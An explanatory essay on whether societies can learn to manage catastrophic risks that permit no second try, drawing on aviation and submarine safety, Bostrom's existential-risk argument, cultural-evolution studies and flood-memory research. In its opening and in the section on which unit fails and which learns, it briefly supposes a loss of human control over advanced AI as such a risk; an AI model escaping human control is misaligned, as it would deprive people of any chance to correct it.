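# Can societies learn to manage risks that allow no repeated trials?

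## What does it mean for a risk to allow no repeated trials?

Most hazardous technologies became safer because people learned from their failures. When ships sank or aircraft broke up, the people who built and ran them worked out why and changed what they did. A risk allows no repeated trials if the failure would leave nobody in a position to do better next time. Examples are a large enough asteroid strike, a nuclear war that ended civilisation and, on some accounts, a loss of control over advanced AI. People may be exposed to such a risk many times but can suffer the failure only once. How anyone could learn to manage it is partly a question about organisations and partly one about cultural evolution, the way practices change as people vary them, copy them selectively and keep or drop them.

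### How an accident becomes a rule

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft that entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner, went through the usual sequence. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes three crashes. One Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing all 43 people aboard, and the Indian inquiry blamed the weather. Another fell into the sea off Elba in January 1954 with 35 aboard. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made modifications to address every cause its engineers could imagine, from engine fires to metal fatigue in the wing, but they did not think of fatigue in the fuselage. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the type lost its certificate of airworthiness.

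Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. It split at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window after about 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 had been real. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. De Havilland's own fatigue test had reached 16,000 simulated flights, but the company had earlier pumped the test fuselage to twice the working pressure, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet that carried passengers had been treated this way. In 1956 the British rules began to require a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been strength-tested before.

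Designers outside de Havilland also learned the lesson. As Wanhill, Molent and Barter recount in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (2016), airliner designers had relied on "safe-life" design, which assumes that no significant crack will appear within a set period. In the late 1950s they moved to "fail-safe" design, in which the structure must still hold with a crack large enough for an inspector to find. Not everyone learned the lesson at once. In early 1958 the US Air Force lost four B-47 bombers to fatigue, having approved the type on static strength alone, and even its reforms after those crashes left out fail-safe design at first.

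So the cycle has four stages: failure, diagnosis, changed practice and spread. The Elba crash showed that something was wrong with the aircraft. The Naples crash showed that the modifications made after Elba had not fixed it, which careful work on them had not revealed. When a failure can happen only once, a society loses both the warning and the check on its response to the warning.

*Societal learning* is lasting change in a society's practices, rules or institutions in response to information about what works. *Failure feedback* is information about a practice that comes from seeing it fail. There is some evidence that failure feedback is especially useful. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of the organisations that launch rockets into orbit, found that they learned more effectively from failures than from successes.

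### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called only those that are both global and terminal "existential". An existential disaster would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

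Bostrom then listed the hazards that shaped people's attitudes to danger: wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, the chemical leak at Bhopal, earthquakes, two world wars, smallpox and AIDS. Humanity survived all of them, and most kinds of disaster on the list happened many times, which let people adjust by trial and error. Before the middle of the twentieth century, he argued, there was no existential risk that anyone could do anything about, so humans had no occasion to develop ways of handling one, through either biological or cultural evolution.

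Bostrom drew two conclusions, the first more secure than the second. The first, which follows almost from the definition, is that a reactive approach (see what happens, limit the damage, learn) cannot work, so people must anticipate the danger and pay for prevention before it appears. The second is that inherited institutions, norms and fears may be poorly suited to the new kind of risk. This is a conjecture about history and psychology, and Bostrom supported it with a list of hazards, without tracing how attitudes to any of them had changed. He worded it cautiously, writing that we "cannot necessarily rely" on what earlier disasters taught. Some of those lessons might still apply; for example, engineers who learned from aircraft to distrust a single reassuring test can be just as careful with another machine.

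James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, restated the difficulty in terms borrowed from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Creatures that solve many problems of one class also learn how to learn, and so make fewer errors on the next problem. In Burton's reading, existential risk calls for the benefits of learning how to learn without the trial and error that normally builds that skill. He also thought Bostrom's categories encourage people to picture a catastrophe as an isolated event that either happens or does not. Most catastrophes that anyone could hope to prevent are the end of a process, and people may be able to observe the early part of that process even when nobody would survive its end.

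### Three conditions that are often run together

"There is no opportunity to learn from errors" could mean that the failure leaves no one to learn from it, that only one system is at stake, with no second copy to experiment on, or that nothing useful can be learned from smaller versions of the failure. A risk can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

An *unrecoverable failure* is one after which those who would have to learn from it can no longer act on the lesson. Extinction is the clearest case. Survivors who had permanently lost the power to change anything would also count, but permanent loss is harder to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a society's failure to recover by a chosen date does not prove that its loss is permanent. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

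The gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table is a small example, which Taleb, Read and colleagues used in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). He is out of the game for good, yet there are other gamblers, and his smaller losses had been telling him something. Taleb and colleagues call this "ruin", and their main point is about repetition. If each exposure carries an independent probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in $n$ exposures is

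$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand exposures and 63% after ten thousand. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. But this conclusion assumes that $p$ doesn't fall quickly as exposures continue. If a society started with a risk of one in a hundred and halved it after every exposure, its total chance of ruin would stay below 2% no matter how many exposures followed. The hard question is whether it could do this without ever seeing the failure.

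Stratospheric geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is a case where only one system is at stake. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* that nobody can test it there without implementing it at full scale. According to The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, Bunzl contrasts this with a vaccine, which a doctor can try on one person without involving anyone else, whereas nobody can enclose part of the atmosphere. Even if the result were disappointing, many people would survive to study it. Small trials might also be informative, since climate-model simulations suggest that a reduced deployment could give a meaningful measurement of the climate's response within a decade.

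A species-killing asteroid meets the first two conditions but not the third. It would leave no one to learn from it, and there is only one Earth. However, Bostrom noted that impacts by smaller meteors help us estimate the probability of a large one.

The Comet is roughly the reverse. There were many aircraft and many surviving engineers, but the FAA's account records no precursor events, and de Havilland's one large test of fuselage fatigue was misleading. The water tank test later provided an informative substitute, so the condition held only until somebody devised it. In other cases, better tests may not remove the obstacle. The German reactor physicist Wolf Häfele, in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), described how reactor engineers split safety into sub-problems and test the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. To judge the whole plant from these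 tests, they need a prior idea of how the parts interact. Larger tests capture more of the interactions, but their results are less general, and a truly full-scale test shows only that one device worked at one time and place.

Häfele also held that nobody could learn ultimate reactor safety by trial and error because the consequences would reach too far: "Every country is too small for that". Thirteen years later the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and Bostrom later listed the accident among the disasters from which people had learned. Häfele had good reason to call trial and error unacceptable for reactors, but that doesn't make it unavailable, because a society that refuses to rely on accidents to learn reactor safety can still learn from one that happens anyway.

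### The unit that fails and the unit that learns

A failure can allow no second try for the people involved and still leave others who can learn from it. In April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank during deep-diving tests, killing all 129 people aboard. The US Navy then set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of every system exposed to seawater or needed to recover from flooding. According to *USS Thresher* (2023) from NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, and has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison is rough, because the earlier period includes two world wars and much older boats, but the navy could make it only because it had more than one submarine.

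The same holds at higher levels. A firm can lose its market while its profession learns. While the Comet was out of airline service for four years, Boeing designed its 707 on fail-safe principles. States can learn from the loss of a ship. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, Britain led negotiations for a treaty on safety at sea. The treaty required passenger ships to carry lifeboats for everyone on board, as HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* describes. Governments adopted it in 1914 and have replaced it four times, most recently in 1974, according to the IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

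In each case the unit that failed was smaller than the unit that learned. It must be smaller, because someone outside the failure has to remain to diagnose it and change what the others do. Individuals belong to firms, firms to professions and states, and all of them to humanity. If humanity is the unit that fails, there is no larger group to investigate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point about an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

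Counting units can mislead, though, if they depend on one another. In a passage reproduced in *Book Review* (2013), Taleb's *Antifragile* contrasts air travel, where one plane's crash does not involve the others, with a global economy in which errors spread. The many banks that existed before 2008 were closer to a single financial system than to independent units. Taleb and colleagues blame this on growing interdependence, which they say the calm data from the 1980s onward had hidden.

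To learn from a disaster, those who survive it also need evidence of what caused it. Recovery crews had raised about 70% of the Comet that crashed off Elba by August 1954, and without that wreckage investigators could not have linked the crack found in the water-tank test to the crash. By contrast, the navy never established why the *Scorpion* sank.

### Which parts of the cycle can be replaced?

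*Proxy learning* is learning about a catastrophe from near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not), smaller accidents, tests, simulations or other hazards. How much people can learn this way is partly a question about learning in general, and computer scientists have studied an abstract version of that question.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. If the agent tries one, it may be ruined, and if it avoids both, it may miss the high reward. No method of learning from experience alone can guarantee a good result. The paper groups the known solutions into three kinds, which assume that every error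 is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

Asking for help turns out to have limits of its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), studied an agent that can consult a mentor, and scored it on the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is its chance of getting through the whole series. They assumed that lessons carry over between similar situations. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ there, then

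$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The assumption is that if the agent copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation $x'$, the loss in safety is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between that situation and the current one. Even with this assumption, a proof shows that in some worst cases an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help indefinitely or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

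These theorems are about a single idealised agent, not a society, but they make two difficulties precise. First, a proxy is less useful the less it resembles the catastrophe, and when nobody has seen the disaster, it is uncertain how close the resemblance is. De Havilland, for example, wrongly thought that its test fuselage was close to the aircraft it sold. Second, the theorems assume a mentor who already knows what to do. Humanity can consult specialists in other hazards, but nobody who has been through this one.

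The Comet's failures exposed the weak point and showed that the first repair had missed it. They also gave regulators and rival manufacturers a reason to accept costly changes, much as the sinking of the *Titanic* did for governments. A test might only expose the weak point, and a frightening near miss might motivate changes without showing what needs fixing. For a risk that allows no repeated trials, the question is which of these effects can be achieved without the catastrophe, and how.

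## How do societies acquire safe practices that nobody designed?

After the Comet crashes, engineers worked out why the cabin had split, and the new rules followed from their explanation. People have also made themselves safe from many hazards that they could not explain. In the north-west Amazon, Tukanoan women turn a poisonous root into bread by a long routine that removes the cyanide, without knowing the chemistry. Cultural evolution researchers study how such routines arise through variation, selective copying and retention. This process can protect people from a danger that nobody understands, but it depends on some kind of feedback, which was plentiful in the best-studied cases and may be lacking for new dangers.

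### How practices vary, spread and last

Cultural variation comes partly from accidents, as when people misremember what they learned or misunderstand the person they are copying. People also experiment and invent on purpose. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) point out in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* that new cultural variants can therefore be better than random, unlike genetic mutations.

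People choose which practices to copy. The simplest method is to try two versions and keep the one that works better. When results are hard to judge, people use rules of thumb, such as doing what most of their neighbours do or what an expert recommends. Copying the majority preserves common practices, while copying successful people can spread new ones. But learners who can't tell which habits made someone successful will also pick up some useless ones.

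Every act of copying introduces small errors. If children learned a practice only from their parents, these errors would usually build up until the practice no longer worked. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, explain that a population can stay close to the best practice if a small fraction of each generation compares what their families taught them with what the most successful people do.

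Finally, groups compete, and a group with a useful practice may outlast, outgrow or conquer its neighbours. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, cite the lobstermen of Maine, whose gangs fought over fishing territory and seem to have become more cooperative internally as a result. Richerson and colleagues give an example in which the competitors never met. Polynesian crews sailed in search of uninhabited islands, and those with better boats or navigation plausibly survived more often and passed on what they knew. Nobody had to compare the boats or know why one was better. Crews that drowned could not learn from their mistakes, so the process depended on other crews having sailed differently.

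### Poisonous roots and poisonous fish

A practice is *causally opaque* when it works but its users do not know why. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made manioc, also called cassava, the best-known example. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin describe the case and dispute part of it. Some varieties of the root contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, and Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day removing it. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it fell every time. Boiling and the steps before it remove most of the cyanide. The women then leave the mash to stand for a few days, which removes a small residue that could cause goitre or nerve damage over the years.

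Henrich argued that nobody could have discovered the value of this last step from experience. The Tukanoans would rarely have seen cyanide poisoning, because their method works. Even if chronic illness had been common, they would have struggled to connect it with their food. He thinks they wait because their elders did, and that natural selection has favoured people who often trust tradition over their own judgement.

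Mercier and Morin accept that no individual would easily invent the whole routine, but they doubt that people follow it blindly. The early steps make the root less bitter and prevent immediate, violent sickness, so anyone who skips them soon notices the effects. When Mercier and Morin asked Dufour whether the waiting changed the taste, she replied that the mash ferments, which gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer. The cook therefore has a reason to wait that is unrelated to cyanide. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have come to like the flavour because they already made their bread this way, and they suggest testing this with a tasting by people from several cultures.

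Either way, the cooks get feedback on most of the process, and on all of it if Mercier and Morin are right. But in the last step the feedback is about flavour, which happens to go along with safety. A quicker method that tasted just as good but left the residue in would probably spread just as well.

People can also abandon a practice they don't understand when their circumstances change. In a passage that a reader posted under Mercier and Morin's essay, the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling described an outbreak of paralysis that he investigated in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. After a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and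 the evolution of human culture* argues that a technique copied without its reasons keeps working as long as the situation stays the same, but that adapting it to a new situation often requires knowing why it worked.

Henrich and Henrich measured the effect of an inherited practice in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where women avoid certain sea animals while pregnant or breastfeeding. Reef fish are the villagers' main source of protein, but some carry ciguatera toxins, which can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. A microscopic marine organism produces the toxins, and they build up in large predators. More than 87% of the women reported pregnancy taboos on the toxic animals that the researchers asked about (moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle). Fewer than 5% reported a taboo on staples such as yams and cassava.

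From interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies, the researchers calculated how often the same women had suffered fish poisoning at different times of their adult lives:

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

The last 28 weeks of pregnancy matter because many women find all fish disgusting in the first three months, regardless of the taboos. The rate was still about 30% lower in those weeks than at ordinary times, and about 60% lower during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that this does not prove the taboos caused the drop. Nearly every woman kept them, so there was no group of taboo-breakers for comparison, and something else about pregnancy could have reduced the risk. A smaller appetite is unlikely to explain the drop during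 breastfeeding, when women need more food and reported craving fish.

Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any of this from direct experience. Most had learned it from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third named other elders, and almost a quarter named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom the villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. The same copying sustains some taboos with no apparent use. About a fifth of the women avoided the meat of land animals, and a minority avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but seem to villagers to resemble morays. The women who avoided these eels also agreed less with the consensus about other foods, from which Henrich and Henrich infer that they had been taught less clearly and had filled the gap by analogy. Such mistakes do little harm where other food is available.

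Individual women did not need to be poisoned to learn, because their villages had plenty of experience to draw on. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% remembered at least one poisoning, with acute symptoms that lasted about a week on average. The illness was common, unpleasant and only occasionally fatal, which made it close to ideal for trial and error. People also partly understand the risk. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records that Fijians elsewhere in the country can name the species they consider dangerous, and in some cases the reef and season too. Harm to a foetus is much harder to notice, so the women who keep the taboos may well be unaware of that part of their value.

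### The wheel experiment

Nobody watched the Fijian taboos or the manioc routine develop, so we can't tell from these cases how much people understood along the way. In an experiment in Lille, published in 2019, researchers imitated the process with chains of five students, each student standing for a generation. The students had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five attempts, saw the speed after each one, and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student.

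The wheels improved quickly. Across 14 chains, the first student's last wheel averaged about 124 metres an hour and the fifth student's about 146, close to the best possible speed of about 154. Two things determine the speed. A wheel spins up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the front. To test whether the students understood this, the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.5.

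In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. The theories made little difference to the speeds but changed what students tried. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle mainly built balanced wheels. They then did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the centre of mass, having rarely seen its effect. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse.

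Later versions of the experiment cast doubt on the finding that understanding did not improve. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports on a repeat of the experiment in Lyon, which used new tests and added a control group who never used the wheel. In that version, understanding rose as the wheels got faster. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Wheel speeds rose again, as did the quality of the written theories, but scores on the picture test were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them. That criticism is fair, but the theory scores have a weakness too, because each participant had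 read the previous one's theory and could repeat a good sentence without understanding it.

For risks without repeated trials, this dispute matters less than the conditions all three experiments shared. Participants saw a measured result within moments of each attempt, and if a wheel failed to roll, they lost only that attempt. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such studies, states that cumulative improvement needs only "selective copying of successful solutions". People can copy selectively only if they can tell which solutions succeeded. When a disaster has never happened, they can't tell this from the record, because every precaution has so far had the same result as taking none.

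Skills that people learn by feel depend on feedback in a similar way. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) presents a mathematical model of skills such as horse-riding, which experts can't fully put into words. In the model, a teacher has to correct only about a tenth of what the learner does. The learner finds the rest by noticing which combinations of movements work well together. But Miton and DeDeo note that some parts of a skill matter so rarely that even a diligent student may never see them in use. A response to a rare disaster would be one such part.

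### What selection does with ten groups and with one

The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price developed in the early 1970s, separates selection between groups from change inside them:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a group's trait, for example 1 if it follows a safe practice and 0 if it does not. The average over all groups is $\bar z$, and $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that average. A group's fitness $w$ is its size afterwards divided by its size before, and $\bar w$ is the average fitness. The covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$ measures how much better groups with the practice fare than groups without it. The change in the practice inside a group is $\Delta z$, and $\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is the average of these changes weighted by fitness. The equation holds for any change,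 so it predicts nothing by itself, but it separates change due to differences in fitness between groups from change within them.

Suppose there are ten groups of equal size and four of them follow the safe practice. A disaster leaves those four whole and halves the other six. Average fitness is $(4\times1+6\times0.5)/10=0.7$. The covariance is the average of $w\times z$, which is 0.4, minus the product of the two averages, $0.7\times0.4=0.28$. If no group changes its ways, the last term is zero, and

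$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{0.4-0.28}{0.7}=\frac{0.12}{0.7}\approx0.17 .$$

The share of the population that follows the practice rises from 40% to 57% because there are fewer people who don't follow it. Nobody has learned anything, and the number of people who follow the practice has not grown. A second disaster of the same kind would raise the share to 73%.

If two of the damaged groups copy the practice from their unharmed neighbours after the first disaster, the last term becomes $(2\times0.5/10)/0.7\approx0.14$, and the practice reaches 71% instead of 57%. This extra rise is societal learning from failure feedback, as when other manufacturers and regulators learned from the Comet. It too depends on having several groups, some of which the disaster spared.

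With a single group, $w$ and $z$ each have only one value, so their covariance is zero and any change has to come from inside the group. If the group dies out, average fitness is zero and the equation has no answer, because there is no later population to measure.

Having many groups doesn't help if they are liable to fail together, as the banks were before 2008. If a disaster hits all ten equally, whatever each did, the covariance is again zero.

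Even in a single world, selection can act among firms, cities and states when a failure is small enough to hurt only some of them. An unrecoverable global failure would not select among them. Unless the same precautions also happen to protect against smaller failures, people have to change what they do in advance to guard against a global one, for reasons other than having seen their existing practices fail.

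### Only one patch

Waring and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the global environment. They argue that competition between groups has driven human evolution in the very long run, and that it works only where there are many groups. Sustaining the planet seems to require global laws, institutions and technologies. But people tend to develop ways of managing a resource only after their society has grown to the same scale as the resource; a continent can't have air-quality laws before it has a continental government. Meanwhile, competition between today's smaller societies favours practices that help each of them extract resources. "The problem is we have only one patch", they write, because selection could produce global safeguards only if there were many global societies, each in control of its own planet.

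Waring and colleagues give only a qualitative estimate that humanity lacks the population structure to evolve such traits, and they do not calculate how many societies would be enough. Their figures compare the speed of selection among nations and companies. There are about 200 nations, with a generation of roughly 250 years, and some 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. That means less than one nation is replaced each year, compared with at least 15 million companies. Waring and colleagues therefore expect companies to adapt far faster than governments. They also expect selection to favour companies that acquire energy and resources regardless of the harm to others, because a company doesn't depend on a territory as a nation does. As evidence, they show that large corporations with more revenue emit more carbon, and that nations with higher human development emit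 more per person. These correlations fit the theory, but they would also appear if wealth simply led to higher energy use, without any selection.

The argument also rests on a contested view of human history. Waring and colleagues describe their theory as new and untested, and call for formal models of the population-structure problem. They add that existing models of environmental governance leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more readily than the models predict. Some global rules already exist, including the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. So the argument gives good reason to think that selection between groups won't produce global safeguards, but it leaves open whether people can produce them another way.

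One kind of selection works on a single system, without rival groups. Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring (2024), in *Evolution and sustainability*, describe "persistence selection", in which an unstable arrangement collapses and another takes its place, so that over time the more stable arrangements remain. Waring and colleagues think this sequential trial and error would be far too slow to override competition between human societies. Persistence selection also requires each collapse to leave something that can rearrange itself, so it could not protect people from a failure they do not survive.

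### When selection rewards the dangerous practice

Selection can also favor harmful practices. In *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, Barrett and Armstrong (2023) object to the idea that culture will solve climate change if left alone. In evolutionary theory, a practice is "adaptive" if those who follow it do better in their local circumstances than they would by doing something else, but it may still leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, neither side can back down alone without risking annihilation. A family in a blood feud may want the killing to end but be in more danger if it alone stops retaliating. And when the environment changes quickly, a group whose members copy the majority may keep its old practices until it dies out.

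The ten groups show how this could happen with a precaution. Suppose no disaster comes, and the six groups without the safe practice use the resources they save to grow by 10%, while the other four stay the same size. The share of people who follow the practice falls from 40% to just under 38%. The share falls even if the growing groups are making a disaster more likely, provided it would kill everybody, because the risk they create is then shared equally by all ten groups. Success-biased copying would speed up the decline, since the groups that look most successful are the ones that skipped the precaution.

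Barrett and Armstrong use examples to show that harmful outcomes like these are possible, but they do not estimate how common they are. Competition may therefore not always undermine safety, but the long survival of a practice does not prove that it is safe, particularly if its main danger has not yet struck.

### Changing the rules on purpose

People can also see a danger coming and agree to do something about it, and Richerson and colleagues put this at the centre of their account. They separate "blind" forces, such as copying errors and natural selection, from "agentic" ones, in which people decide what to invent, copy or forbid. They see policy as a way to use collective choice to avoid the results of natural selection. They remark that in science fiction competition between planets might solve global problems, with terrible consequences for the losers, but that "we are presumably on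 our own". Waring and colleagues largely agree, and also place their hopes in foresight, planning and collective action, though they expect these to run against the interests of existing groups.

People clearly do change institutions on purpose, but the examples that Richerson and colleagues give are mixed on whether they can do it well without feedback from failures. Governments deliberately set up the League of Nations after one world war and the United Nations after another, but the reformers had already seen the kind of war they wanted to prevent, and the UN followed the League's failure. The UN's climate convention is closer to foresight, since governments agreed to it before the worst effects of warming. But Richerson and colleagues call its success "so far inadequate", and governments still get feedback, because they can measure the warming as it proceeds and correct their policies.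 A later section uses the historical record to examine whether societies have ever adopted strict safety rules before a disaster.

Richerson and colleagues also offer a simple model of such changes. Somebody proposes a new rule and recruits supporters, while others defend the existing one. The rule changes when its supporters hold the balance of power, which is why institutions often stay the same for years and then change suddenly, as the law on same-sex marriage did in some countries. One obstacle in the model is that people usually know the advantages and drawbacks of the current arrangement better than those of the proposed one. This obstacle is about as large as it can be for a disaster that has never happened, because the drawbacks of a precaution are plain but nobody can observe the disaster it prevents. Richerson and colleagues say that researchers on cultural evolution have studied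 collective decisions less than individual ones, so their case for deliberate reform rests more on examples than on a tested theory.

Societies can also use selection deliberately. Suppose that the ten groups are companies, and that a regulator halves the market share of the six without the safe practice. As before, the practice rises from 40% to 57% of the market, but without anyone being harmed. Waring and colleagues propose something similar for fossil-fuel use, with carbon taxes, tariffs and treaties to reverse the direction of selection. This doesn't require multiple planets, because the selection takes place among companies or countries within one world.

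But the regulator has to know which practice is safe. In the original example, that information came from which groups the disaster spared. A regulator who acts in advance has to rely on proxy learning from theory, tests, near misses or other hazards. If the theory is wrong, the rule will spread the wrong practice just as efficiently, and it may stop companies from trying anything else, much as the students in Lille who inherited half a theory stopped exploring the other half. Once a good rule is in place, people have to keep paying for it through all the years without a disaster.

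## What happens to a safety practice when the danger stays away?

A danger may not recur for a century. Researchers can check whether people keep up their precautions through such a gap by looking at where they built villages along rivers that seldom flood badly.

### Nine centuries of villages

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, dated the founding of 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. For each of seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, they compared settlements founded in the 25 years before the flood with those founded in each of the two 25-year periods after it. Their main measure was the height of a settlement's centre above the normal level of the nearest watercourse.

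In the first generation after a flood, people built higher up than before. The second generation built at about the old heights again, and the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, and that chroniclers' records made no difference to where ordinary people built.

Some of the evidence for this conclusion is weak. The rest of the country, outside the Vltava's catchment, was supposed to serve as a control, but heights rose and fell there too, and the rise was larger. Fanta and colleagues explain that many of these floods struck much of central Europe, including the control area, which is plausible but leaves the study without an unflooded region for comparison. Among the 252 places they could check against flood maps, the share inside flood zones did not differ significantly between the periods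 before and after floods. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, roughly 10 to 15% of new settlements were in flood zones even after major floods, which Fanta and colleagues attribute partly to a growing population running out of safer land.

They also offer an explanation that involves no forgetting. Villagers needed water every day, whereas a great flood came once in several generations, so they may have remembered the danger and accepted it. A village's location can't show whether its people had forgotten the danger or accepted it. However, the need for water doesn't explain the timing by itself, because water was just as useful in the first 25 years after a flood as in the next 25. Either people came to give the danger less weight or the good higher sites had filled up. Keeping a precaution going takes a reminder if people have forgotten the danger, and an easier way to be safe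 if they have knowingly accepted it.

### How a long calm shrinks a danger

Written records may not prevent this kind of forgetting. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, compared Chinese archives from the Yellow River basin with tree rings for the years 1470 to 1900. They used each source separately to sort the years into five levels, from severely dry to severely wet. The two classifications matched in only 39% of the 208 years with enough records, though most of the mismatches were between neighbouring levels.

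Song and colleagues then rescored the tree rings, classing each year as wet or dry relative to a moving window of years instead of the whole period. The match with the archives improved most when the window was 20 to 40 years long. This fits the idea that the people who wrote the records called a drought severe when it was unusual in their own lifetimes. In a computer simulation, observers who judged the weather by their own experience produced the same pattern, but those who judged it by the whole shared archive did not.

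The effect is small. The best windows improved an already weak correlation by about 5% over the full period, and by about 20% on average within two-century stretches. Tree rings are also only a rough guide to rainfall. The simulation shows that generational forgetting could produce the pattern, but other causes might too. Still, these writers seem to have judged extremes by recent memory, although their society had an unusually long written record.

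Psychologists have found something similar in much simpler choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave students problems such as this one, in which each point was worth two cents:

| | Lose 3 points for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 points, otherwise lose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3 | 3.2 |
| Chosen by students who read the odds | 64% | 36% |
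| Chosen by students who sampled the outcomes | 28% | 72% |

The first group of students read a description like the one in the table. The second group saw only two buttons. They could click each as often as they liked to see what it produced, and then picked one for a draw that counted. Most students in the first group paid the small certain cost, as if buying insurance, while most in the second took the gamble.

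The main reason is that people draw small samples. Across all the problems, a typical student tried each button about seven times. The chance of seeing no loss in seven draws from the risky button is $0.9^7$, or 48%. Of the 25 students who sampled this problem, 12 saw the loss less often than its true frequency, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Students also relied more on their recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

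Some critics replied that this is sampling error, not a quirk of judgement, because a student who has never seen a loss is reasoning sensibly from the available evidence. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the full explanation. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, describe an experiment that suggests the same, although its rare event was a prize. People chose 25 times between a certain 2 points and a gamble with a 1% chance of 101 points and otherwise 1 point. Both options paid the same on average, and the odds were on the screen. People took the gamble 55% of the time in the first five rounds, before they saw any results. Once they could see the results, the figure dropped to 41%, although the results added nothing to what they had already read about the odds.

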